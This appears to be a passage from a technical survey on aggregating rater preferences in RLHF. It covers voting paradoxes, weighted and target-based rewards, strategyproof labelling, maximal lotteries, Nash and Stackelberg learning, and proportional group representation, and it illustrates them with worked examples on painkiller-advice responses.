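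A developer could reply that some dimensions are more natural than others. Raters can easily judge whether a response has too many warnings, but the first axis of the 30-degree version is harder to justify because it adds warnings and explanation together and counts warnings about 1.7 times as much. This reply rules out some eccentric choices, but how much a response adds and what it emphasises seem no less natural as dimensions than caution and detail.

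### Winning on every dimension and losing overall

Separate majorities prefer response x to z on each dimension. Groups A and C (65% of raters) prefer x's level of caution, and groups A and B (75%) prefer its level of detail. Yet groups B and C (60%) prefer z overall. Group C prefers z because it wants an explanation. Group B dislikes the explanation but gains slightly more from the extra warnings than it loses from the added detail, because moving from x to z reduces the caution part of its squared distance by 5.76 and increases the detail part by 4.76.

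This resembles Ostrogorski's paradox. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, gives an example with five voters and three issues. The table restates it with raters who decide whether a response should include warnings, an explanation and sources, and who care equally about all three.

| Quality | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
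| Warnings | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes, 3–2 |
| Explanation | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes, 3–2 |
| Sources | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes, 3–2 |
| All three or none? | all | all | none | none | none | none, 3–2 |

Voting on each quality separately produces a response with all three. But raters 3, 4 and 5, who form a majority, each want only one of the qualities, so they prefer a response with none.

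The cycle remains when raters vote on each quality separately. Starting from the response with none of the qualities, a majority would add warnings, a different majority would then add an explanation, and a third would add sources. But a majority prefers the response with none of the qualities to the one with all three. Each of the other seven combinations loses to a response that differs in a single quality, so none of the eight is a Condorcet winner. Deciding the qualities separately gives a definite answer only because raters never vote directly between the response with all three qualities and the one with none.

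*On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* calculates that the strict form of the paradox has a probability below 2% in large electorates with three issues. With two issues, it cannot happen. These results cover yes-or-no issues under particular assumptions about voters, so they provide only limited reassurance here. The comparison between x and z has only two dimensions, yet x wins on both and loses overall because raters care how far a response is from what they want.

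Separate votes can even produce a response that every rater likes less than an available alternative. Suppose that raters fall into three equal groups, each wanting a different one of the three qualities. A rater gains 3 points from the quality they want and loses 1 point for each of the others. Two thirds of raters vote against each quality, so the resulting response has none of them and is worth 0 points to every rater, although a response with all three would be worth 1 point to each.

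Stanford's chapter applies a general theorem about yes-or-no qualities and separable preferences to this problem. A procedure that can produce any combination of qualities and never rewards misreporting must decide each quality by a separate vote, though the support required may differ between qualities. Such procedures are generally not Pareto efficient, meaning that they can select one combination when another would be better for some raters and worse for none. To guard against strategic raters in this setting, developers may therefore have to give up some trades that would benefit everyone.

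### Separate scores and their weights

Developers can also give each quality its own reward, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and add the rewards with weights. For caution and detail this gives

$$r(a)=w\,r_{\text{caution}}(a)+(1-w)\,r_{\text{detail}}(a).$$

Suppose raters compare every pair of responses in the painkiller example twice, once for each dimension. On caution, 65% rank the responses x, z, y and the rest rank them in reverse. On detail, 75% rank them y, x, z and the rest rank them in reverse. Neither dimension has a cycle. Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward to each set of comparisons gives the following scores.

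| Response | Caution reward | Detail reward | Total with equal weights | Total with 40% on caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| y | −0.42 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| z | 0.00 | −0.76 | −0.38 | −0.45 |

Response x comes first if caution has more than about 48% of the weight, and y comes first if it has less. Choosing the weights therefore settles the trade-off on which majorities cycled. Raters could vote on the weights without producing a cycle, but only because no weighting makes z win. The 65% who prefer x to y would choose a high weight on caution, but the 60% who prefer z to x could not choose a weight that makes z win.

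The best argument for adding scores is that the order of the calculation makes no difference. With majority votes it can. In Nurmi, *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, three advisers compare two applicants for a university chair on research, teaching and funding. Two advisers favour applicant A on most criteria, so A wins if each adviser first reaches an overall view. But most advisers favour B on teaching and on funding, so B wins if the advisers first vote on each criterion. *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making* (2012) likewise describes the result of Ostrogorski's paradox as unstable with respect to the level of aggregation. Suppose instead that rater $i$ gives response $a$ a numerical score $s_{ij}(a)$ on quality $j$, and that there are $N$ raters. Then

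$$\sum_j w_j\Big(\frac1N\sum_i s_{ij}(a)\Big)=\frac1N\sum_i\Big(\sum_j w_j s_{ij}(a)\Big).$$

Averaging scores over raters first or over behaviour dimensions first gives the same total, provided that all raters use a comparable scale and the same set of weights. Using the same weights is a strong assumption if raters disagree about how much harmlessness matters.

Asking one person for an overall judgment can still produce cycles. Nurmi also considers someone who compares three universities on publications, teaching and external impact. The three criteria rank the universities A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If the person prefers whichever university is better on most criteria, they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, had already argued that preferences based on many criteria should produce such cycles, and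 cited experimental evidence of them. Psychologists still dispute how often people have cyclic preferences, because inconsistent choices can look like cyclic ones. A rater who counts criteria this way would give the reward model cyclic preferences even if all raters agreed, but adding weighted scores instead would prevent this.

### Targets instead of weights

A weighted total lets a very good score on one quality make up for a very bad score on another. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) proposes setting a target for the scores instead. In its example, 60% of people prefer a driving policy designed for comfort to one designed for speed. If people judged mixtures by averaging, a half-and-half mixture of the two would have 45% support against the comfortable policy. Yet a majority might prefer the mixture to either policy, because it does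 acceptably well on both comfort and speed.

Their method uses a separate preference matrix for each criterion. When a mixture of options $\pi$ faces another mixture $\pi'$, the vector $P(\pi,\pi')$ records the support for $\pi$ on every criterion. The developer specifies a target set $S$ of acceptable vectors, and the Blackwell winner is the mixture whose worst shortfall from the target is smallest:

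$$\pi^*\in\arg\min_{\pi}\max_{\pi'}\;\mathrm{dist}\big(P(\pi,\pi'),\,S\big).$$

The name refers to the mathematician David Blackwell, who studied games with several kinds of payoff at once.

Suppose the target in the painkiller example is at least 50% support on both caution and detail, and distance from it is the larger of the two shortfalls. Response x has only 25% support on detail against y, and y has only 35% on caution against x. The Blackwell winner gives x 37.5% of the time and y 62.5%, which gets at least 41% support on both dimensions against any alternative. If the developers required only 40% on detail, the proportions would be reversed. Setting the target therefore takes the same kind of judgment as setting the weights, although a minimum level of support may be easier to explain to raters than a weight of 0.48.

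Bhatia and colleagues prove that a suitable target set can reproduce any weighting, but that some Blackwell winners do not correspond to any informative weighting. When the target set is convex, convex optimisation can find the winner efficiently. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with the number of criteria and with the square of the number of options, so the method suits a short list of policies better than the open-ended responses of a language model.

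They also tested the method with people. In the first stage, 50 participants compared five driving policies on five criteria, including speed, predictability and collision risk, and gave an overall preference. Policy C won overall and also won under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried. They had fixed two target sets before collecting the data, and each produced a mixture of the five policies. In the second stage, 41 new participants compared these mixtures with the original policies. One mixture beat C with 66% support, but 71% preferred C to the other mixture.

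The win over C has a one-sided p-value of 0.03. Because the hypothesis required only one of the two mixtures to beat C, a standard correction for two attempts would raise it to about 0.06. The study provides suggestive evidence that using targets can find something that using weights misses, and clearer evidence that the choice of target matters.

The result may also not carry over to chatbots. The simulated car chose a new policy from the mixture every 18 time steps, so participants saw the different driving styles combined in one journey, but a user who asks a chatbot about painkillers gets only x or only y.

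### Strategic rating

Deciding dimensions separately makes exaggeration less useful. The mean ideal point in the painkiller example has a caution level of 1.4. If developers aimed for the mean, group B could raise it to 4, the level it wants, by claiming to want about 11.4. If they aimed for the median, that claim would change nothing, because 65% of raters would still be at zero. A rater above the median can move it only by reporting a level below it, which would move it further from what that rater wants.

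Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that rules that add fixed artificial votes before taking the median also have this resistance. Developers can use such votes to favour one side. If they consider omitting a needed warning worse than giving an unnecessary one, they could choose the 70th percentile for caution instead of the 50th. The target would become (4, 0), group B's ideal point, and y would be the response nearest to it.

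The protection covers the target position but not necessarily the response that developers select from a limited list. With honest reports, the median is (0, 0) and developers select x. If group B claimed to want a detail level of 2, the median would become (0, 2) and the nearest response would be z. Group B slightly prefers z to x, so it gains from lying, even though the new target is further from its ideal point than the old one.

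In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study such incentives in RLHF. In their model, each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, and labellers may answer comparisons as if they had different weights. The paper shows that two existing methods for diverse preferences give labellers an incentive to misreport. In one of them, a single labeller can make the trained policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating the importance of a feature that nobody cares about.

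A method that never rewards misreporting achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward, where $k$ is the number of labellers. With 40 labellers, that is 2.5%. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that, without further assumptions, such a method must either always follow the same labeller or always choose between the same two options. In some cases, either approach gives almost everyone almost no reward.

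Their alternative estimates each labeller's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature and then chooses a policy that does well even under the least favourable plausible estimates. It assumes that the model can produce every combination of average feature levels within some range for each feature. The painkiller example violates this assumption because the three responses and their mixtures cover only a triangle. When the assumption holds and the weights are known exactly, the best policy puts each feature at the top of its range if the median weight is positive and at the bottom if it is negative, which amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

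With estimated weights, labellers can still gain a little by misreporting. For labeller $i$, the gain is at most a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeller, and $\kappa_i$ is larger when the labeller's comparisons are less informative about the possible policies. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Four times as many comparisons would halve it.

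The guarantee on average reward is more demanding. One part of the possible loss shrinks as developers add labellers, but another part grows in proportion to $k\sqrt{d/n}$. To keep the second part from growing when the number of labellers doubles, each labeller must provide four times as many comparisons.

The proof that the first part shrinks also assumes that the median weight is close to the mean. This assumption fails when a minority cares much more about a feature than the majority does. If 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it a weight of −1, the median is 0.1 and the mean is −0.34. The method would then include as much of the feature as possible, even though this lowers the average reward. Recruiting more labellers from the same population would not fix the problem.

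## Training toward an unbeaten mixture of responses

In the painkiller example, a majority prefers another response to any single one the model gives, but a suitable mixture of x, y and z does not lose to any single response on average. Some researchers therefore argue against breaking the cycle. They would drop the scalar reward, which has to rank the responses, and train the model toward the mixture.

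### Maximal lotteries

A lottery is a probability distribution over responses. To compare lotteries $p$ and $q$, draw one response from each and take the majority margin between the two. The expected margin is

$$M(p,q)=\sum_{a,b}p(a)\,q(b)\,M(a,b),$$

where $M(a,b)$ is the majority margin of $a$ over $b$. A maximal lottery is a lottery $p$ with $M(p,q)\ge 0$ for every $q$, so no other lottery beats it. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. Halpern and colleagues note that later researchers rediscovered it under other names, including the von Neumann winner.

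That name comes from game theory. In the game, two players each secretly pick a response, and the player whose response is less popular pays the other the majority margin. Because one player's gain is the other's loss and both have the same options, John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a mixed strategy that never loses on average. This strategy is the maximal lottery, and linear programming can find it even for long lists of responses.

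With the painkiller responses, the game is rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes of 0.30 for x over y, 0.50 for y over z and 0.20 for z over x. A mixture has a margin of zero against itself, and that margin is a weighted average of its margins against the responses it contains. If none of those is negative, all of them must be zero:

- against x: $0.20\,p(z)-0.30\,p(y)=0$
- against y: $0.30\,p(x)-0.50\,p(z)=0$
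- against z: $0.50\,p(y)-0.20\,p(x)=0$

The first equation makes $p(z)$ 1.5 times $p(y)$, and the third makes $p(x)$ 2.5 times $p(y)$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the lottery gives x 50% of the time, y 20% and z 30%. Against x, for example, it wins 50% of comparisons (0.5 × 50% + 0.2 × 35% + 0.3 × 60%).

In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Response y, the Borda favourite, gets the lowest probability because z beats x by the smallest margin. The large win of y over z raises y's Borda score, but in the game it means that a small probability of y is enough to offset x's losses to z.

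The lottery never uses a response outside the Smith set. If a mixture sometimes gives w, the rude refusal that everyone ranks last, it is not maximal, because it loses to a second mixture that leaves out w and keeps the other responses in the same proportions. The two tie on average when the first gives x, y or z, and the second wins whenever the first gives w.

### When the solution is a single response

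Liu and colleagues prove that the solution is a mixture exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. If no two responses tie and there is no Condorcet winner, every response loses to another, so the solution must be a mixture. Conversely, a Condorcet winner beats any lottery that sometimes gives something else, so only the lottery that always gives the Condorcet winner is unbeaten. They also show that a mixture must contain at least three responses, because if it contained only two, always giving the more popular one would beat it.

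They describe this as preserving minority preferences, and they prove that, under their assumptions, Condorcet winners become rare when there are many responses. But a minority's favourite, whatever the minority's size, appears in the lottery only if majorities conflict with each other. If there are two responses and raters split 51 to 49, the lottery always gives the first. In the five-rater case it always gives a, although two of the five rank a last.

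The lottery can also change abruptly. Suppose more and more members of group B, who barely distinguish z from x, start choosing x over z. As the majority for z over x falls from 60% towards 50%, the probability of y falls to zero, while x rises to 62.5% and z to 37.5%. Once a majority prefers x to z, x is the Condorcet winner and its probability jumps to 100%.

### Nash learning from human feedback

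Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the game into a training method in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The method, NLHF, replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the first. The aim is a policy with the best worst-case win rate against any other policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

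where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a rater prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its policy alone.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that this objective yields a maximal lottery. If an indifferent rater counts as half a vote for each response, the win rate of $a$ against $b$ equals $\tfrac12+\tfrac12 M(a,b)$. Halving every payoff and adding a constant doesn't change which strategy is best, so the game with win rates as payoffs has the same solution as the game with payoffs $M$. The result also holds when raters must pick one response, provided that they pick at random when indifferent. Raters who tend to pick the response they see first would distort the result, so developers should shuffle the order.

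The lottery also doesn't depend on how often raters see each pair. Oversampling x changed the Borda winner in the painkiller example, but it leaves the lottery at 50%, 20% and 30% as long as the preference model still predicts every share correctly. But if raters never compare x with z, the model has to estimate that share without direct data.

Maximal lotteries are also connected to Arrow's theorem. Maura-Rivero and colleagues summarise a 2020 result by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, which applies Arrow's conditions to people's preferences over lotteries instead of single options. Under certain assumptions about those preferences, exactly one method treats everyone alike and satisfies both unanimity and independence, and its top choice is the maximal lottery. Independence here means that the group's comparison of two lotteries depends only on the responses they contain. A new response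 can still change the relative probabilities of the others. With only x and y available, the model would always give x, but adding z raises the probability of y from zero to 20%. Adding or removing a response that gets no probability, such as c in the five-rater case, has no effect.

### Preference models that can represent a cycle

A preference model can be a network that takes both responses as input together, which lets it represent any pattern of majorities. But comparing nine responses then takes at least 36 runs of the network, one for each pair, whereas scoring them with a reward model takes only nine.

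A cheaper design runs the network once per response and gives each response a short list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of one score. With two numbers $(u_a, v_a)$ per response, the predicted log-odds that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ can be

$$s(a,b)=u_a v_b-v_a u_b.$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ reverses the sign, so the two predicted shares always add up to 100%. Geometrically, the embeddings are arrows from a common origin, and $a$ beats $b$ if the shorter turn from $a$ to $b$ is anticlockwise. Three arrows spread around a circle can therefore each beat the next.

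Two numbers per response are enough to reproduce the painkiller majorities exactly. With x at (1, 0), y at (−1.07, 0.62) and z at (−1.07, −0.41), the formula gives log-odds of 0.62 for x over y, 1.10 for y over z and 0.41 for z over x, or 65%, 75% and 60%. Longer lists of responses may need more numbers per response, with the log-odds as a sum of several such terms. Enough terms can represent any set of shares strictly between 0% and 100%.

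The guarantees depend on the sign reversal. According to *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025), training on the preference game can ensure Smith consistency, meaning that all the model's responses come from the Smith set, but only if the preference model satisfies certain antisymmetry conditions. Several preference models in current use are not guaranteed to satisfy them. For instance, a network that reads both responses together might give x a 65% chance against y in one order and y a 40% chance against x in the other, though the two should add up to 100%.

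The same paper finds that when a game's payoff is a function of the preference share, a broad class of functions preserves both Condorcet and Smith consistency. These guarantees may therefore hold even if the model systematically overstates or understates the size of majorities.

### Why self-play can go in circles

Swamy and colleagues show that NLHF requires training only one language model, because its two players face the same game and would make identical updates from the same starting point. This avoids training two models against each other, which takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. In their method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), the model produces several responses to a prompt and the preference model compares them. Each response's win rate against the others is its reward for the next step of reinforcement learning.

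This reward changes as the policy changes. If the policy initially gives x, y and z equally often, y has the highest win rate and the first update favours it, as it would under an ordinary Borda reward. As y becomes more common, x's win rate rises, because x beats y. Ordinary RLHF instead keeps the initial reward, so it keeps training the policy toward y.

The trouble is that the reward can go on changing indefinitely. When x is common, training favours z. Then z becomes common and training favours y, and after that x again. For a single prompt, the idealised update is

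$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a)\,e^{\eta\,w_t(a)},$$

where $w_t(a)$ is the win rate of $a$ against $\pi_t$ and $\eta$ is the step size. Let $p^*$ be the maximal lottery. In the painkiller example, its win rate against any policy is exactly one half, and from this we can work out how the policy's distance from it changes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\pi_{t+1})-\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\pi_t)=\log\Big(\sum_a \pi_t(a)\,e^{\eta\,w_t(a)}\Big)-\frac{\eta}{2}\;\ge\;0.$$

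The inequality holds because the policy's average win rate against itself is also one half, and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The policy therefore never gets closer to the lottery. With very small steps it circles the lottery at a nearly constant distance, and with larger steps it spirals outward until it puts nearly all its probability on one response at a time.

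The average of the successive policies does converge. Any fixed response's margin against this average equals its average margin against the individual policies. Suitable learning algorithms guarantee that no fixed response would have done much better over the whole run than the policies did. Each policy's margin against itself is zero, so no response can beat the average by much. For one choice among three responses, Swamy and colleagues bound the remaining error by $8\sqrt{\ln 3/T}$ after $T$ rounds, which falls to 0.1 after about 7,000 rounds. Convergence is faster when one response clearly beats all the others.

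Averaging is awkward for language models because developers would have to store many versions of the model and pick one at random for each answer. The practical variant of SPO instead returns the version that does best on validation data. That is reasonable if there is a Condorcet winner, but when majorities cycle, the chosen version may almost always give the same response.

Other algorithms make the latest policy converge. Nash-MD, from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, blends the current policy with the base model before each update and compares new responses with those from the blend. Repeatedly pulling the policy toward the base model damps the circling, and the policy approaches, at a rate proportional to $1/T$, the solution of a game with a KL penalty. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to image generators and adds a penalty for moving far from the previous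 policy to stabilise the updates.

### What the KL penalty does to the target

The penalty also changes the solution. In the game with a penalty, each side pays for moving away from the base model:

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tfrac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{base}})+\tfrac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

This game always has exactly one equilibrium, even if ties among responses allow several maximal lotteries. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 for players who choose better options more often but not always. The equilibrium policy satisfies

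$$\pi^*(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(a)\,e^{\beta P(a\succ\pi^*)}.$$

This is the RLHF solution with one difference. The reward is now the response's win rate against the trained model's own output.

| Base model (x, y, z) | β = 10 | β = 50 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 44%, 32%, 24% | 51%, 23%, 27% | 50%, 20%, 30% |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 60%, 15%, 25% | 52%, 18%, 30% | 50%, 20%, 30% |

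Under stronger optimisation, both base models lead to nearly the same mixture. Ordinary RLHF produced y 97% of the time at β = 50, and a Copeland reward left the base model's proportions unchanged at any β. The β values are not exactly comparable, because win rates and fitted rewards have different units, but the direction of change still differs.

With a penalty, the mixture can be narrowly beaten. When training starts from equal probabilities with β = 10, a model that always gave x would beat the mixture by about 52 to 48. The base model's bad answers also keep some probability, though only about 0.2% for the rude refusal w. In the five-rater case, the Condorcet winner a gets 64%, b 31% and c 5%.

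In return, the penalty reduces the effect of small changes in the data. Ma and colleagues, who use such games to evaluate AI agents, prove that for a broad class of penalties the error in the equilibrium is at most proportional to the error in the estimated margins, and that a stronger penalty gives a tighter bound. Without a penalty no such bound exists, as the jump from 62.5% to 100% showed. Developers who estimate margins from a few hundred raters therefore have a reason to keep some penalty even if they don't trust the base model's preferences.

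### Experiments with cyclic preferences

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on three options with cycles of different strengths, so the correct mixture varied. They ran 50 million training steps and recorded how often the policy chose each option over the whole run. SPO's frequencies matched the correct mixture almost exactly. A comparison method that kept retraining a reward model usually ended up choosing a single option.

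They also trained a simulated four-legged robot with circular preferences over where it ended up. Each direction lost to the directions just ahead of it, and within a narrow slice of directions a more distant position was better. By symmetry, the ideal policy spreads its final positions evenly around a circle. During training, the robot's final position moved in full circles. This matches the theory, but the spread is even only over the training run as a whole. Stopping at a particular moment could produce a robot that walks in roughly one direction.

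The experiments described above did not use language models, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues used three copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They asked the model to name its favourite colour out of red, blue and green. They generated 2,048 comparisons from an artificial population, then trained one copy with SPO and another with ordinary RLHF, using the third as the reward model.

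| Simulated raters | Ordinary RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three rank blue, red, green; two rank red, green, blue | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
| The same raters, without green | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
| Three equal groups in a cycle | Always one colour (green in the reported run) | About a third each |

The first two rows reproduce the five-rater case in a real language model, with blue, red and green in place of a, b and c. The last row is weaker evidence. To keep the SPO model exploring, the researchers made a tenth of each training batch an equal mixture of the three colours and increased a bonus for varied output. Both changes push the model toward equal probabilities, which is also the correct answer for a symmetrical cycle. An uneven cycle like the painkiller example, with a target of 50%, 20% and 30%, would have been a better test.

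When Swamy and colleagues randomly reversed some of the preferences in robot-control tasks, SPO matched the reward-model method in some environments but did noticeably worse in others. They attribute the shortfall to the reward model averaging out errors in individual labels. A preference model trained on many comparisons might do the same, but they left that question open.

### Different answers by chance

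The most obvious objection to a mixture is that two people who ask the same question may get different answers for no reason. Pásztor and colleagues consider this undesirable where consistency and reliability matter, and a question about medicines is one example. Defenders can reply that a mixture arises only when, whichever single answer is chosen, a majority prefers another. Developers could also make one random draw per user, so that each person gets consistent answers. Neither point helps if a response in the mixture is wrong or unsafe, but that fault comes from the raters' preferences and could also affect a single winner.

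The model also has to keep randomizing its responses after deployment. If an operator changes the sampling settings so that the painkiller model always gives its most probable response, that response will be x, and 60% of raters will prefer z to x.

The probabilities are harder to explain to raters. Group B is 35% of the population, but its favourite, y, appears only 20% of the time. If five percentage points of raters move from group B to group A, the lottery still gives x 50% of the time, but y falls to 10% and z rises to 40%. Group A has grown, yet the model gives that group's least favourite response, z, more often. The lottery is designed to make the mixture hard to beat. Representing groups in proportion to their size requires a different method.

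A related complaint concerns preference matching, which means that the model's probabilities reflect the raters' shares, so a 60–40 split between two responses produces a 60–40 split in the output. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* proves that no smooth transformation of the payoffs can achieve exact matching in general, but leaves open whether a different penalty term could do better. The result won't trouble someone who thinks a consistent majority should prevail, but it weighs against presenting NLHF as a way to reproduce the diversity of raters' views.

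### Stackelberg learning

Pásztor and colleagues propose a game in which a Leader gives a response, and a Follower then sees it and tries to give one that raters prefer. They call the method Stackelberg learning from human feedback, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied games of this kind. Without a KL penalty, the Leader gains nothing from randomizing, because the Follower always sees the Leader's response before choosing its own.

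The Leader therefore does best to follow the minimax rule and give the response whose worst defeat is smallest. As with the minimax rule generally, this can be a response that loses every comparison. In the painkiller example, the Leader gives x. The Follower replies to x with z, to z with y and to y with x.

The Follower is useful when a user can reject an answer and ask for another. After x, it would offer z and then y, so every user would see their favourite within three attempts. With three independent draws from the maximal lottery, 88% of group A would see their favourite, x, compared with 66% of group C for z and 49% of group B for y. But much of the Follower's advantage comes from not repeating answers. A model that sampled from the lottery without repetition would also offer all three responses in three attempts.

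Pásztor and colleagues compared the approaches by training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They judged responses with a preference model derived from HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 dialogues that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Nash-MD's responses beat those from a reward-based method in 61% of comparisons. The Leader did equally well against the reward-based method and tied with Nash-MD. The Follower's revisions beat the Leader's own responses 60.5% of the time and Nash-MD's 59% of the time. When the researchers asked the Nash-MD model to improve its own responses, the new versions beat the originals only 49% of the time.

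These results favour methods that train directly on pairwise preferences, but no people judged the outputs, and the scores came from the same kind of preference model that guided the training. The Follower also had a first draft to improve on. In a larger test with an eight-billion-parameter model, an AI judge on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark preferred the original model's answers to a reference model's 9% of the time, the Leader's 35% and the Follower's 45%, after adjustment for length. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, the original model scored 67%, the Leader 72% and the Follower 62%, so the Follower broke more instructions than the Leader despite its higher AlpacaEval score.

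## Giving groups of raters proportional weight in the output

The maximal lottery does not represent groups of raters in proportion to their size. Some researchers think a fair model should give each group a share of the output that matches its share of the population.

### Group preference matching

Xiao and colleagues develop this aim in the same paper that connects majority-vote labels with Copeland's rule. They begin with raters whose vote shares fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly. There is then a distribution $p$ over responses with

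$$\frac{p(a)}{p(a)+p(b)}=P(a\succ b)\quad\text{for every pair,}$$

so the model's relative probabilities for any two responses equal the raters' split between them. When majorities cycle, no such distribution exists. Xiao and colleagues therefore divide the raters into groups that each fit a Bradley–Terry model, find the matching distribution for each group, and average these distributions in proportion to group size. They call the result the group preference matching distribution.

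Groups A, B and C are a valid division in the painkiller example. Everyone in group A prefers x to both alternatives, so the group's matching distribution always gives x. Group B's always gives y and group C's always gives z. The average is 40% for x, 35% for y and 25% for z.

A valid division always exists, because each rater can be a group of one. Suppose a rater chooses the higher of two neighbouring responses in their ranking with probability $1-\epsilon$. In the matching distribution, each response is then $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ times as likely as the one above it. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the probability of the rater's favourite approaches one. With groups of one, averaging the raters' distributions therefore gives each response a probability equal to its share of first places in this limit. Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship, because it is equivalent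 to picking a rater at random and giving that person's favourite.

Xiao and colleagues also state that every valid division leads to the same distribution. Their proof treats a group's matching distribution as the average of its members' distributions, in which case regrouping the raters could not change the total. But a group's matching distribution can differ from that average. Suppose one rater ranks a, b, c and another ranks c, b, a. As one group, they split evenly on every pair, so their matching distribution assigns probability 1/3 to each response. As separate groups, they assign 1/2 to a, 1/2 to c and 0 to b.

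The result is unique if everyone in a group must have the same favourite, because each group's distribution then always gives that favourite. The painkiller example allows only this kind of division. In any group that mixes the three rankings, the log-odds around the loop from x to y to z and back to x add up to more than zero, so the group does not fit a Bradley–Terry model.

Ordinary RLHF does not produce this distribution. Starting from equal probabilities with β = 1, it would give x 35%, y 38% and z 27% of the time. Xiao and colleagues suggest estimating the share of raters who rank each response first, $p^*$, and training on $p^*(a)/(p^*(a)+p^*(b))$ instead of the vote shares. The fitted rewards then equal $\log p^*$ plus a constant, so a single reward can produce proportional output even when majorities cycle. But this reward no longer describes the pairwise votes. In the example, it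 would predict that 62% of raters prefer x to z, when 40% do. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs many more raters and labels than current datasets provide.

### Inferring group sizes from comparisons

Most datasets contain comparisons rather than first choices, and a preference matrix does not determine the first choices. If half the raters rank a, b, c and half rank c, b, a, every comparison is tied and nobody likes b best. Every comparison is also tied if half rank b, a, c and half rank c, a, b, but then half the raters like b best and nobody likes a best.

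Kim and colleagues show that the matrix still limits how large each group can be. Anyone who likes $a$ best prefers it to every alternative, so the share of such raters cannot exceed $a$'s lowest share of support,

$$u(a)=\min_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b).$$

Their method, population-proportional alignment, gives each response a probability proportional to this upper bound:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{u(a)}{\sum_b u(b)}.$$

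In the painkiller example, the bounds are 0.40 for x (against z), 0.35 for y (against x) and 0.25 for z (against y). These add up to 1, and so must the true group sizes, so each group is exactly as large as its bound. The method recovers the 40–35–25 split without data on who made which comparison. In the five-rater case, it gives probabilities of 60% to a, 40% to b and 0% to c.

When the bounds add up to more than 1, the output is only roughly proportional. If every comparison among three responses is tied, each bound is 0.5 and each response gets a third of the output, even one that no rater likes best. Near-copies can also distort the result. If the model produced a second version of z and raters were evenly split between the two, each version would have a bound of 0.25. Together they would get 40% of the output, although only 25% of raters like one of the two best.

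Kim and colleagues prove that the method has four properties:

- Moving a response up in some raters' rankings never makes it less likely.
- If everyone prefers one response to another, the method favours the first.
- Every response gets at least a fraction $\alpha$ of its share of first places, where $\alpha$ depends on the population and is at least $1/\sum_b u(b)$.
- A group cannot, by misreporting its preferences, raise its favourite's probability above the midpoint between the group's own share and 100%.

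Neither unregularised RLHF nor NLHF has the last two properties. The limit on misreporting is loose, since a group of 20% of raters might reach 60%, but it is often tighter in practice. In the painkiller example, the proof implies that no group can make its favourite more likely by misreporting.

The guarantee of proportionality is weak when there are many responses. With $M$ responses, no method that uses only the preference matrix can guarantee a value of $\alpha$ above $2/M$ for every population. With 20 responses, a group is therefore guaranteed at most a tenth of its proper share. Proportionality also conflicts with Condorcet consistency, which leaves the minority with nothing when there are only two responses. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter that shifts probability toward responses with higher bounds. At the parameter's extreme, the method becomes the minimax rule.

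They tested the method on film recommendations, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, and on a three-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table compares the purely proportional version with a standard method, which is RLHF for the films and DPO for the language model. Win rates are measured against a random choice of film for the films and against the original model for the language model. An $\alpha$ of 1 means that every group gets at least its full share.

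| Task | Win rate, proportional | α, proportional | Win rate, standard | α, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 60% | 0.49 | 78% | 0 |
| Favourite colours (simulated raters) | 62% | 0.09 | 86% | 0.00 |
| Level of expertise in answers | 76% | 0.14 | 77% | 0.13 |
| Style of answers | 84% | 0.50 | 85% | 0.38 |

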